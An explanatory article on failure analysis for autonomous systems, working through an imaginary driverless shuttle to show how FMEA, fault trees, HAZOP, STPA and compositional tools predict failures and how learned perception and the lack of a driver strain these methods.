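# Failure analysis of high-integrity autonomous systems: how far it can predict the consequences of failure

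## What failure analysis is asked to predict

In failure analysis, safety engineers work out, before a system enters service, what can go wrong in it and what harm would follow. (Engineers also use the name for the separate practice of examining parts that have already broken.) Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, traces the job back to three questions that Kaplan and Garrick posed in 1981: what could go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. Makers of aircraft, railway signals and chemical plants have long answered these questions. Developers of driverless vehicles and mobile robots have inherited their methods, but it is an open question whether these still give answers at a cost a project can bear.

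### From fault to harm

Our example is an imaginary driverless shuttle that has to brake for anything in its path. Its failure probabilities are round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. A camera detector and a radar detector each look for obstacles. Fusion software merges their outputs and passes on an obstacle if either detector has found one. A planner works out whether and how hard to brake, and a brake controller turns the planner's command into pressure at the wheels. A monitor, which is a simpler component with its own sensor, watches the main system and can stop the shuttle. It has no brakes of its own, so its stop command goes through the same brake controller.

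| Label | Component | Task | Probability of failure per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Camera detector | Finds obstacles in video | 10⁻³ |
| R | Radar detector | Finds obstacles by radar | 10⁻³ |
| F | Fusion | Merges the two detectors' reports | 10⁻⁵ |
| P | Planner | Works out when and how hard to brake | 10⁻⁵ |
| B | Brake controller | Applies the brakes | 10⁻⁶ |
| M | Monitor | Demands a stop, through B, if the main system misses a danger | 10⁻⁴ |

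Suppose that the computer running the fusion software has a damaged memory cell. The damage is a fault, which is a defect or abnormal condition in a component that may cause it to fail. Engineers still describe what happens next using the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published in 2004 by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. The fault is dormant until the software uses that cell. The stored position of a pedestrian is then wrong, and this wrong internal state is an error. When the wrong position reaches the planner, fusion has failed, because it no longer delivers the service that the rest of the shuttle needs. The way it failed, here by producing a wrong output rather than no output or a late one, is its failure mode.

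Avižienis and colleagues treat the failure of a component as a fault in the larger system that contains it, so the chain starts again one level up. The planner, working correctly on a wrong position, orders no braking, and the shuttle rolls on at full speed toward a crossing. That is a hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm in some surroundings. Whether harm does follow depends on things outside the shuttle. If the crossing is empty, nobody notices. With a pedestrian on it, and a monitor that fails to step in, the chain ends in an injury. (Usage varies. Lundteigen keeps "hazard" for the source of harm itself, such as the spinning drum of a washing machine, and calls the door opening mid-cycle a hazardous event.)

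Besides the missed pedestrian, an analyst has to foresee false alarms, which are warnings or protective actions when the danger they guard against is absent. For example, the same fusion software could report an obstacle on an empty road, and the shuttle would then brake hard in front of a following van. Harm can also occur when every component behaves as specified. The planner may be slowing gently for a cyclist when the monitor, whose specification covers only distance, triggers an emergency stop, and the van runs into the back of the shuttle. Engineers call this kind of harmful joint effect an unintended interaction.

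### How rare a dangerous failure has to be

A high-integrity system is one that must perform a safety function with a very low probability of dangerous failure. The best-known figure for "very low" comes from aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, sets a limit for catastrophic failure conditions in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Such a condition would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft, and its probability must be on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, which is about one occurrence in 114,000 years of continuous flight. A separate rule bars any design in which a single failure could cause such a condition, however small its calculated probability.

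The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour came from a rough calculation. In the 1960s, the British regulators certifying Concorde started from one severe accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's systems. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all catastrophic system failures together. Adding up the probabilities of every such failure seemed onerous, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred possible catastrophic failures and allowed each one 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA has kept this figure because aircraft certified under it and the accompanying fail-safe rules have had an acceptable record. It also warns that 10⁻⁹ is neither a goal nor an expectation for accident rates.

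IEC 61508, the reference standard for industrial equipment, is an international standard for electronic safety systems with four safety integrity levels (SILs). At the top level, SIL 4, a function that works continuously or often may have a dangerous failure rate between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour. Lundteigen reports that some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, while many railway signalling functions meet it.

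Road vehicles have their own standard, ISO 26262, with Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) that run from A to D. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that an ASIL is a required degree of rigour, with stricter testing and documentation at higher levels. Engineers set the level by rating how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. Only the worst combination of these ratings leads to ASIL D, according to *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), which lists some kinds of unwanted braking among its examples. Braking on a false alarm can therefore get the same rating as failing to stop. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a target of 10 failures per billion hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour, for ASIL D hardware.

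These similar figures measure different things. The aviation limit applies to each catastrophic condition, SIL 4 applies to one safety function, and the car target covers only random hardware failures that violate a given safety goal. Software bugs do not cause failures at random as chip wear does, and engineers have no broadly accepted way to establish software reliability statistically, according to Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, an account of the safety work behind BMW's first "eyes-off" driving system. Developers instead rely on disciplined methods that have worked well on past projects. A vehicle can therefore meet its 10⁻⁸ hardware target without a comparable figure for its software.

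### Four ways to question a design

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each component can fail and works out how each failure would affect the rest of the system. One row for the shuttle might record that a late radar report leaves the camera as the only timely detector. The FAA considers an FMEA of every electronic part infeasible for equipment built from modern microcircuits, so analysts often examine functions instead and make up for the lost detail with cautious assumptions. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the method covers only component failures, considers them one at a time and needs a detailed design.

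A fault tree works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with an unwanted event, such as "the shuttle does not brake for a pedestrian", and works back through a diagram of AND and OR gates to find which combinations of component failures could cause it. A minimal cut set is a combination that is enough to cause the event, but would not be if any one failure were removed. One example is the camera, radar and monitor failing together.

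In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to each flow or function. For braking, the team would consider what would happen if there were no brake command, if the vehicle braked harder than the planner commanded, or if the command came late. The method began in processing plants, but Lundteigen considers it suitable for most processes in which something flows, including data and sequences of tasks. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) uses a modified form to look for errors in the model of the world that a robot builds from its sensors.

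Analysts use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to identify which control actions would be unsafe in which circumstances, whether or not anything has failed. For example, an emergency stop that is right when a child runs into the road is dangerous on a railway crossing. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* counts unsafe interactions between components among the causes of accidents, even where no component has failed. It recommends starting the analysis while the design is still a concept, a stage at which an FMEA would have nothing to work on.

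### What autonomy takes away

There is no agreed definition of autonomy. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), written for a working group of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, lists three features that have some consensus: the system makes its own decisions in pursuit of a goal, people intervene little, and the surroundings are complex and unpredictable. On this view a robot on an assembly line is automated rather than autonomous, because the factory controls its surroundings so tightly that engineers can predict everything it will do. McDermid and colleagues use the word more broadly and include London's driverless Docklands Light Railway. But they too attribute its good safety record to controlled surroundings, since barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic. A shuttle on a public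 street has far less protection of either kind.

An autonomous system also has no driver. In older machines, a person handles many of the failures, and the safety analysis relies on this. Aircraft makers may assume that a pilot's corrective action succeeds if the crew will recognise the warning and the task does not overload them. Analysts do not assign a probability to crew error because the FAA does not consider such estimates feasible.

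In cars the same credit is called controllability, the driver's part in the ASIL rating. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping assistant. A driver cannot control a violent jerk of the steering even with both hands on the wheel, so a limiter built to ASIL D caps the steering force. The limiter does not prevent a gentle drift out of the lane, but the driver will probably correct it. With the driver there, one lane-keeping failure per thousand hours may be acceptable, and developers can check that rate on the road. Without the driver, the safety requirement falls on every component that detects a danger or reacts to it. The numbers are only illustrative, but the gap between 10⁻³ failures per hour and the 10⁻⁸ of ASIL D hardware gives some idea of how much safety depended on the driver.

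At Levels 4 and 5 of the industry's 0-to-5 scale of driving automation, no human takes part in the driving. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that controllability cannot apply directly at these levels. They would instead rate the vehicle's own fallback by the probability that it brings the vehicle to a safe enough state in the time the fault allows. They also distinguish the fallback a vehicle is designed to have from the one available in a given scene, since a vehicle that relies on pulling over cannot do so if something blocks the shoulder. This is still a proposal, and its thresholds need calibrating for each type of vehicle and operating condition. Even if the industry adopts it, the analyst must also predict how the fallback itself can fail. A monitor can detect that the brakes have weakened, as Leahy and colleagues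 point out, but someone still has to work out whether the vehicle should then brake earlier, stop altogether or keep to easier conditions.

The surroundings pose a different problem because the list of hazards is open-ended. BMW's system worked only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Even for a product that narrow, Werling and colleagues know of no method that can be said to find every hazard. Their view carries some weight because they had to get the system approved. Engineers also check many requirements against a model of the surroundings, which omits any condition that nobody anticipated.

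Learned components make failure harder to define. A service can fail because it departs from its specification or because the specification was inadequate, and either way the analyst needs some idea of correct service to compare it with. The developers of a camera detector never write down in full what a pedestrian looks like. They train the detector on examples, so its objectives, as McDermid and colleagues put it, "are not directly defined". Engineers can still impose a requirement from outside, for instance that the system must detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within a metre along the road. Werling and colleagues use this requirement as an example of one that perception systems cannot meet with certainty, since thorough enough testing always reveals violations. They see this as the main obstacle to applying ISO 26262, under which engineers are expected to resolve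 every error they find. Engineers can resolve a bug, but a detector will always miss somebody in some combination of light, clothing and weather. A miss is also not always a failure of the braking function, since missing a pedestrian in one video frame does no harm, while missing them in a run of frames on the approach to a crossing might kill someone.

The older methods are still useful. McDermid and colleagues want to supplement rather than replace them, and looking for single points of failure is as worthwhile on a robot as on an aircraft.

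### Three meanings of "tractable"

An analysis is tractable if it is feasible with the available computing time, analysts' effort and test evidence. A project can have plenty of one of these and too little of another.

The computing time needed to check every combination of working and failed components grows rapidly with the number of components. If each of the shuttle's six components either works or fails, there are 64 combinations, which a person could check by hand. With sixty components, there are more than 10¹⁸ combinations.

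According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, many of the detailed analyses in ISO 26262 become very burdensome or even impossible for automated vehicles, because their hardware is so much more powerful than that of older car controllers. In their first pass over the hazards, Werling and colleagues reduced the work by keeping only the conditions that affect the consequences of bad behaviour by the vehicle, and dropping those that merely make it more likely. They dropped rain, for example, reasoning that it makes a late stop more probable but doesn't change the collision that follows. They say this made the hazard analysis tractable, and they bring the missing conditions back at a later stage.

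Showing that the numbers in the analysis are true of the real machine requires test evidence. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex, integrated aircraft systems may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's possible states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. Proving a finished road vehicle safe through test driving alone would take a large fleet and many years.

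Knowledge of a system's structure can cut that bill, and Werling and colleagues work through a simplified case. Three sensors of different types look for pedestrians, and the vehicle brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Allowing for the limited sample, the estimated probabilities of a miss are p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. The vehicle fails to react when two or more sensors miss the same pedestrian, which has the probability

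p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

The developers would need a hundred times as much data, about 100,000 stops without a miss, to support the same estimate by testing the whole system as a black box. This reduction in data depends on the sensors missing pedestrians independently of one another, which Werling and colleagues assume only for a first analysis. If fog blinds two sensors in the same encounter, the system could miss pedestrians far more often than estimated. An analyst could multiply the shuttle's 10⁻³ for the camera by its 10⁻³ for the radar to get 10⁻⁶, but would need tests, including some in fog, to show that the two fail independently.

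## Setting the scope and listing the failures

Before estimating any probabilities, the analyst has to decide which outcomes count as losses, what to treat as part of the shuttle, and where the shuttle will drive. A failure that falls outside these limits will not appear in any later calculation.

### Losses, boundaries and surroundings

Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026), in *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*, analysed a system that moves driverless delivery vans around a depot. Their eight hazardous events range from lost brakes to an emergency stop that does not work, and all eight end in a collision with a pedestrian. None covers a van that brakes for no reason, although human-driven vehicles share the yard and could run into it. That may not matter much at depot speeds, but it does on a public street. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in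 *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, count a car that stops at a roundabout for a non-existent cyclist as potentially hazardous. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, point out that passengers can also fall when a vehicle brakes unexpectedly. An analysis that listed hitting a pedestrian as the only loss would find no danger in a shuttle that often braked for no reason.

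The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has settled some of these questions for cars. Its standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards that can arise even when no component is faulty. It includes misuse that developers could reasonably foresee, but leaves cyberattacks and eye damage from a lidar's laser beam to other standards. It also covers remote staff who assist or operate a vehicle, if their work can create a hazard, so an analyst who follows the standard must consider the shuttle's control room.

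In the depot, a central computer sends each van an updated path ten times a second, so Pandey and colleagues include the computer, its fixed sensors and the staff's controls in the system. A van must stop if the link breaks or a message is more than three seconds late. A van at 15 miles per hour covers about 20 metres in three seconds, but they chose that limit on the basis that it covers 10 metres, the range of the van's own sensors. An analyst who included only the van in the system would have had no reason to check this calculation.

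The assumed operating domain can change the requirements just as much. The depot's fixed sensors need ASIL C if vans drive faster than 10 miles per hour among people walking freely. Keeping people out of the driving area lowers the rating to ASIL A. If the vans also stay below 10 miles per hour, the rating drops to QM, for which ordinary quality management is enough. The lower ratings are valid only while the gates to the driving area stay shut.

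### How finely to divide

Hawkins and colleagues would split "people" in the description of a shuttle's operating domain into children and adults, because the differences between them affect safety. For an indoor robot, "wall" is too coarse a category because some lidars cannot detect translucent material. But they also warn that too much detail makes the analysis take more effort than the analysts have available.

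The number of questions grows quickly. Suppose the shuttle's analyst distinguishes four types of road user, five kinds of weather, four lighting conditions and six road layouts. That gives 480 combinations, and applying ten guide words to each gives 4,800 questions about the camera detector alone. Splitting each type of road user by three kinds of clothing would bring the total to 14,400.

A coarse entry in the list of failures can lead to unnecessary restrictions as well as missed hazards. *When and How Severely* (2026) examines how much sensor noise a learned driving model can tolerate in six scenarios. A single noise limit for all six was stricter than necessary in four of them, so a vehicle with one "sensor noise" entry would have to give up driving that it could do safely. Averages can also hide danger, because two kinds of disturbance may push the vehicle off its path by the same average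 distance even if one causes mostly small errors and the other causes severe errors more often.

In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) divided a lane-keeping system into services, capabilities, functions, implementations and data sources. They worked at the level of capabilities and functions so that their list would not depend on a particular sensor or algorithm. They hope that other manufacturers could reuse such a list, much as aircraft makers keep lists of known hazards and extend them for new features such as the Airbus A380's steerable landing gear. But lane recognition and vehicle tracking are separate entries even if both use the same forward camera, so the list would not show that mud on the lens could disable both. Molloy and McDermid leave such shared failures to further work.

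A workable rule is to split an entry only when its parts would have different consequences or need different remedies. The analyst can also divide entries more finely as the design becomes more detailed. Hawkins and colleagues suggest using HAZOP while the components are undecided and FMEA once engineers have chosen them. In their example, a passenger shuttle's cameras work poorly in strong, low sunlight, so the shuttle may drive too close to the footpath. Before engineers chose the cameras, the analyst could have written little more than "wrong distance to footpath".

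### Failure modes of hardware, software and learned perception

For hardware, the analyst can often describe a failure mode physically, such as a valve sticking in the brake controller or a wire breaking. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* contrasts this approach with the usual one for complex systems, which is to list the ways a system can fail to deliver its function. FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, classifies faults by duration as permanent, intermittent or transient. A part that is about to break may fail only now and then. According to Molloy and McDermid, total camera failure is now rather rare, but manufacturers have less control over intermittent failures and processing errors.

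For conventional software, the analyst asks how the output could be wrong, as in the earlier HAZOP questions about the brake command. Safety engineers adapted HAZOP for software in the 1990s, and it works well if the output is simple, such as a single number for brake pressure.

A camera detector describes a whole scene, so Molloy and McDermid went back to the original HAZOP guide words and reinterpreted them for perception. "No" became a missed object, and "other than" a wrong classification. They dropped "before" and "after" because it matters which objects are in the vehicle's model of the world, not the order in which it found them. The table applies some of their guide words to the shuttle. For position, "more" and "less" refer to the reported distance, as in their tables for cruise control.

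| Guide word | Deviation in the camera detector's output | What could follow | Where to look for causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Missed object: a pedestrian on the crossing does not appear | No braking, if the radar misses them too | People half hidden by trees or by each other; low sun |
| As well as | Phantom object: a pedestrian appears on an empty road | Hard braking in front of the van behind | Reflections in glass; people on posters |
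| Other than | Wrong class: a cyclist appears as a pedestrian | The planner expects walking speed and brakes too late | A cyclist partly behind a parked car |
| More, less | Wrong position: the reported distance is too large or too small | Braking too late or too early | A child who resembles a distant adult; a steep road |
| Late | Late output: a correct report arrives after the last chance to stop | A collision at reduced speed | A crowded scene that takes longer to process |

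The fusion step accepts an obstacle reported by either detector, so the system misses a pedestrian only if both fail, but a single false detection by the camera is enough to trigger the brakes.

Molloy and McDermid added "intermittent" because of real failures. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. In the seconds before the crash, its software kept changing its classification of her and discarded its record of her previous movements each time. At one point it predicted that she would move along the left-turn lanes instead of across the road. An analyst who considered "missed object" and "wrong class" separately might never have thought of this sequence. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest adding "erroneous but credible", for wrong information that looks believable. Software can easily reject a forward radar's report of an object behind the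 vehicle, but it cannot easily tell that a pedestrian reported at 40 metres is really at 30.

Not every deviation is a hazard. Molloy and McDermid show a Tesla display on which a cloud formation appears as a crossing truck, and consider this unlikely to be dangerous because the image will disappear as the car moves on. Another Tesla identified the moon as an amber traffic light, which could have been hazardous because the car might have slowed for no reason apparent to the drivers behind it. The analyst therefore has to apply each guide word in a particular driving situation, record the consequences and possible causes, and, where needed, write a safety requirement to make the failure rarer or less harmful.

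For camera-based lane centring alone, Molloy and McDermid's tables contain 26 deviations, each considered on motorways, other main roads and urban streets. Filling in so many similar rows invites mistakes. Their table for emergency braking reverses the effects of distance errors, listing early braking for an overestimate and late braking for an underestimate. Their cruise-control table has them the right way round. Some readers may feel that competent designers would catch most of the listed problems anyway, but Molloy and McDermid reply that such problems are reaching deployed vehicles. This is a fair answer. However, they chose their guide words with reported failures in mind, so we cannot tell from their examples how well the method finds new failures.

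### Why one entry covers many situations

All 26 lane-centring deviations have "incorrect interpretation of camera data" among their causes. A phrase that short is good enough for hardware, where "valve stuck closed" describes one physical condition and an engineer can look for a remedy. But a learned component's misinterpretations have much less in common with one another.

A worn chip usually fails at a time unrelated to who is crossing the road. By contrast, a trained detector normally gives the same output each time it receives the same image, so whether it misses a pedestrian depends on the image. Similar images tend to cause similar mistakes. Molloy and McDermid note that learned models often generalise poorly beyond their training data and are often overconfident on inputs that were rare in it. The detector's failures therefore cluster in particular kinds of scene, and its confidence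 score may give no warning of them.

Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and every one it misses is a wheelchair user at dusk. If they make up one encounter in 200, the detector misses a fifth of them. On a route past a care home, where they might make up a tenth of encounters, it would miss one pedestrian in 50, which is 20 times the average rate. Successive video frames help little because they look much alike. A second camera with the same software also helps little because, as Hawkins and colleagues point out, identical components fail on the same inputs.

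An entry such as "misclassifies pedestrian" therefore needs subdividing by situation. Some divisions reflect differences between pedestrians. *PCICF* (2025), on how pedestrians cross roads, cites ISO 8800, a standard on AI in road vehicles, for the need to consider size, age and pose in training and test data. Other divisions come from three sources of uncertainty that Molloy and McDermid describe: the model itself, the quality of the input and use outside the intended scope. The detector might miss a crouching child in clear daylight, an adult seen through a wet lens, or anyone in snow if its developers trained it only for a warm city. More training data might fix the first problem, but the wet lens needs a wiper or a lower speed, and the shuttle should stay in the depot when it snows.

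Test results need the same subdivision, because a good result in rain is not evidence of performance in fog until someone checks that it carries over. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) examines whether a learned lidar detector that meets its performance target under one condition also meets it under another, which none of the earlier work it reviews had done.

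### Where components and people meet

A list organised by component can still miss failures in the connections between components. The camera detector might pass all its tests and then report positions in a format that the fusion component misreads. In *Assuring the Integration of Autonomy*, Allsopp, Calford and colleagues (2021) present a taxonomy of faults that arise when engineers combine AI-based components with existing systems or with each other. They intend each category to lead engineers to suitable remedies, but describe the taxonomy as a working version.

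Some of the system's connections are to people, such as the remote operator of a driverless shuttle. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) start by drawing the activities of person and machine side by side and marking each point where information passes between them. At each point they ask whether the person is using the output as the designer intended. They also ask six questions about the machine, including how often its output is acceptable and whether a small change in input causes a large change in output.

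Larwood and colleagues use an invented example of an AI system that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. The recommended sequence may keep changing, or a busy controller may be unable to understand it in time. After this happens repeatedly, the controller may start to ignore the system or accept its advice without understanding it. An FMEA of the software would probably record the unstable output but not the controller's loss of trust. Larwood and colleagues describe their method as a starting point, and it is not yet clear how much it would find in a real control room.

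### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 covers problems like the wheelchair user at dusk. The detector has what ISO calls a functional insufficiency, meaning an inadequacy in its specification or performance, and dusk is part of the triggering condition that turns it into dangerous behaviour. ISO acknowledges that such an insufficiency could also be called a systematic fault. But engineers applying ISO 26262 assume that the intended function is safe and look for departures from it, whereas this detector may be working exactly as built. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) warns that even a perception module rated QM under ISO 26262 can create a hazard this way, without any hardware failure.

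ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. If the shuttle's developers know that low sun blinds the camera, they can improve the camera or stop the service at those hours, then test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They can't take these steps for a hazardous scenario that nobody has thought of, and even a long list of known hazards gives them little idea of how many are missing.

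Developers can find some omissions before they deploy the vehicle. Hawkins and colleagues recommend reviews by experienced people from a range of backgrounds, with simulations to help them picture each scenario. Developers can also automate part of the search. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that generates scene layouts, with features such as narrow passages and hidden obstacles, and runs a robot's navigation software through them in simulation. Any layout in which the robot breaks a safety limit is added to the known hazards so that engineers can work on a remedy. The search can find only dangers that the layouts can represent, so it would probably not discover that low sun blinds a camera.

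For the rest, developers need data from real traffic. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, ISO 21448 recommends exploratory drives and long-term fleet tests. It also requires a process for monitoring vehicles after release. Hawkins and colleagues propose comparing the recorded scenarios with the analyst's list to find what the list lacks. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes the reverse, checking which combinations of driving behaviour, road and weather the vehicles have covered. It defines 21 behaviours that an analyst might combine with road and weather conditions, and suggests labelling fleet logs with both. Its developers have not yet done this with a real fleet. Even if the vehicles cover every combination, a log may contain no record of a pedestrian whom every sensor missed, unless someone saw the near miss or the shuttle hit the pedestrian.

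When a new hazard turns up, the analyst has to revisit earlier decisions. After a near miss with a wheelchair user, for example, the analyst may need to split "pedestrian" in the operating domain and work through the guide words again for the new entry. It would be worth checking whether the radar has trouble with wheelchairs too.

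## Tracing a failure through the system

If the radar also misses wheelchair users, only the monitor can make the shuttle stop for them. Analysts find such dependencies by following each failure on their list through the design until it affects the wheels or another component compensates for it.

### Two FMEA rows and a fault tree

An FMEA works forward from one failure at a time. These are two of the shuttle's rows.

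| Component | Failure mode | Immediate effect | Effect on the shuttle | What could still prevent harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion (F) | Leaves out an obstacle that a detector reported | The planner orders no braking | It keeps its speed toward the obstacle | The monitor demands a stop |
| Brake controller (B) | Applies no pressure when commanded | The wheels turn freely | It does not brake, whether the planner or the monitor demands it | Nothing on board |

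Ready-made lists help fill in the second column. Eclipse S-CORE's *FMEA Fault Models*, a checklist for vehicle software, includes messages that never arrive and messages that arrive too late, so a late obstacle report would get its own row.

The brake controller's row shows a weakness in the design, since the monitor has to brake through the component that has failed. The fusion row is less conclusive because it relies on a working monitor, and no row covers fusion and the monitor failing together.

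A fault tree covers combinations of failures. The analyst starts from "no braking for an obstacle" and works down, asking at each level what could cause the event above. Each letter now stands for the relevant failure of its component, so C means the camera detector misses the obstacle.

- No braking for an obstacle, if either:
  - B: the brake controller applies no pressure, or
  - the brake controller receives no command, which requires both:
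    - M: the monitor demands no stop, and
    - the planner orders no braking, because of any of these:
      - P: the planner itself fails
      - F: fusion leaves out the obstacle
      - C and R: both detectors miss it

With ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and", the whole tree is

T = B ∨ (M ∧ (P ∨ F ∨ (C ∧ R))).

Multiplying out the brackets, as in ordinary algebra, gives

T = B ∨ (F ∧ M) ∨ (P ∧ M) ∨ (C ∧ R ∧ M).

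The minimal cut sets are therefore {B}, {F, M}, {P, M} and {C, R, M}. Of the 64 combinations of working and failed components, 45 leave the shuttle without braking, and each contains at least one of these sets. The analyst can review four sets instead of 45 combinations because the model is coherent, meaning that an additional failure never prevents the unwanted event. On an aircraft, {B} would break the FAA's rule against single failures with catastrophic effects.

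The tree for braking on an empty road is different because, with either-or fusion, any one of the six components could cause unwanted braking on its own. Analysts sometimes confuse the two kinds of failure. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) revises a fault tree for an emergency braking system that must recognise a sign, because an earlier version wrongly equated one kind of faulty alert with a lost alert. The new tree treats confirming a sign that is not there and failing to confirm a real one as separate failures.

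### Composing the rules automatically

A hand-drawn tree soon goes out of date as the design changes. In the failure propagation and transformation calculus (FPTC), the analyst instead describes each component separately, with rules that map incoming deviations to outgoing ones, and software combines the rules. *A Method to Generate Reusable Safety Case Argument-Fragments from Compositional Safety Analysis* (Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, 2016) uses six deviations: early, late, omission (a missing output), commission (an output that should not be there), and wrong values that are either "subtle" or "coarse". A value is coarse if the receiving component can clearly recognise it as wrong. A component may create a deviation, pass it on, turn it into another kind or absorb it.

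Some of the rules for the shuttle's fusion component would be:

```
camera.omission,   radar.omission  → obstacles.omission
camera.omission,   radar.noFailure → obstacles.noFailure
camera.late,       radar.omission  → obstacles.late
camera.commission, radar.wildcard  → obstacles.commission
```

Under the first rule, fusion misses an obstacle if both detectors miss it. Under the second, the radar makes up for the camera. "Wildcard" means that the radar's output makes no difference. Each input has seven possible values, counting "noFailure", so a complete set of rules has to cover 49 combinations. Where the analyst has written no rule, the software can model a deviation as passing through unchanged. Šljivo and colleagues treat this as the worst case, but fusion can make a deviation worse. If fusion takes a while to process a late report, the planner may receive it too late to brake, which is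 as bad as an omission.

The software first runs every component with normal inputs and records any deviations in its output. It then reruns each component that receives a new deviation, and stops when no more appear. If only the camera misses a pedestrian, the deviation ends at fusion. If both detectors miss the pedestrian, the deviation passes through the planner, and the shuttle's safety depends on the monitor. According to *Model-based Dependability Analysis*, by Sharvia, Kabir and colleagues, the main drawback of FPTC is that each failure or combination of failures needs a separate analysis. Covering every combination of up to three failed components in the shuttle would take 41 runs.

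HiP-HOPS (Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies) works backwards and avoids these repeated runs. Engineers annotate each output in their design diagram with its possible causes. For fusion, they would write

no obstacle from fusion = F ∨ (no obstacle from camera ∧ no obstacle from radar).

The software replaces the two detector terms with C and R, inserts the result into the planner's expression, and continues to the brakes. It produces the same tree and cut sets as above, along with an FMEA that includes combinations of failures.

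This makes design changes easy to try out. Suppose engineers want fewer phantom stops and make fusion accept only obstacles that both detectors report. The fusion expression becomes F ∨ C ∨ R, and {C, R, M} is replaced by {C, M} and {R, M}. If either detector misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian's safety now depends on the monitor.

### Injecting failures into a behavioural model

Engineers can avoid writing propagation rules if they have a model of what each component does. They add failure modes to this model, then run a model checker, a program that explores every state the model can reach and looks for violations of a safety requirement.

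*Architectural Modeling and Analysis for Safety Engineering* (Stewart, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compares the two approaches using an aircraft's brake pedal. With written rules, engineers label the failed pedal sensor's output "no service" and specify how each later component passes the problem on. In the behavioural model, the sensor outputs zero, so the brake control unit calculates as if the pilot had not pressed the pedal. The model checker then reports that pressing the pedal no longer produces brake pressure.

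Suppose the shuttle's planner brakes when the reported distance to an obstacle falls to 15 metres, and a fault freezes that distance at 40 metres. The model checker would show the pedestrian getting nearer while the reported distance never changes and the planner never brakes. From an FPTC rule that turns one wrong value into another, the analyst would learn only that the planner's output may be wrong.

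Tools differ in where the model comes from. Analysts use the modelling language AltaRica to build a dedicated safety model in which events such as "failure" move components from one state to another. xSAP, a tool from the Italian research institute FBK, automatically adds faults from a library to an existing model. *Efficient Anytime Techniques* describes how such tools obtain cut sets. Selected variables represent faults, and a cut set is an assignment of values to those variables that leads to a violation.

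Stewart and colleagues applied their own tool to an aircraft wheel-brake model with 141 possible faults. They found that a pedal sensor with inverted output could cause braking by itself, without the pilot ordering it. They suggest comparing the sensor with the pedal's mechanical position, or fitting three sensors and taking a majority vote.

Sharvia and colleagues point out that executable design models usually become available late in a project, when changes are expensive. Analysts can write propagation rules earlier, while the design is still rough.

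### Assumptions that autonomy breaks

The six deviations in FPTC leave out the size of an error. Suppose the shuttle needs 12 metres to stop and, as before, brakes at a reported 15. If the reported distance is 10% too long, it starts braking 13.6 metres from the pedestrian and stops in time. If the reported distance is 30% too long, it starts braking at 11.5 metres and hits the pedestrian. Both errors are "subtle" wrong values, so the same rule covers the harmless one and the dangerous one. A camera report can also contain a phantom on the left and miss a pedestrian on the right at the same time, but these rules allow only one deviation per input.

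The rules also have to stay the same from one scene to the next. In the version Šljivo and colleagues describe, a given combination of input deviations always has the same result. If developers replace the shuttle's either-or fusion with a trained network, the weight it gives the camera may vary with the light and the background. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *SoK* when they mapped how attacks on sensors affect autonomous vehicles. In their maps, a sensor's error passes through fusion only if that sensor dominates, and some later links are marked as dependent on the scene. This is more realistic, but it takes expert judgement. Two experts mapped each attack independently and then settled their differences. A cautious analyst could assume that a miss by either detector is enough to cause a miss after fusion, but the analysis would then give the design no credit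 for having two detectors.

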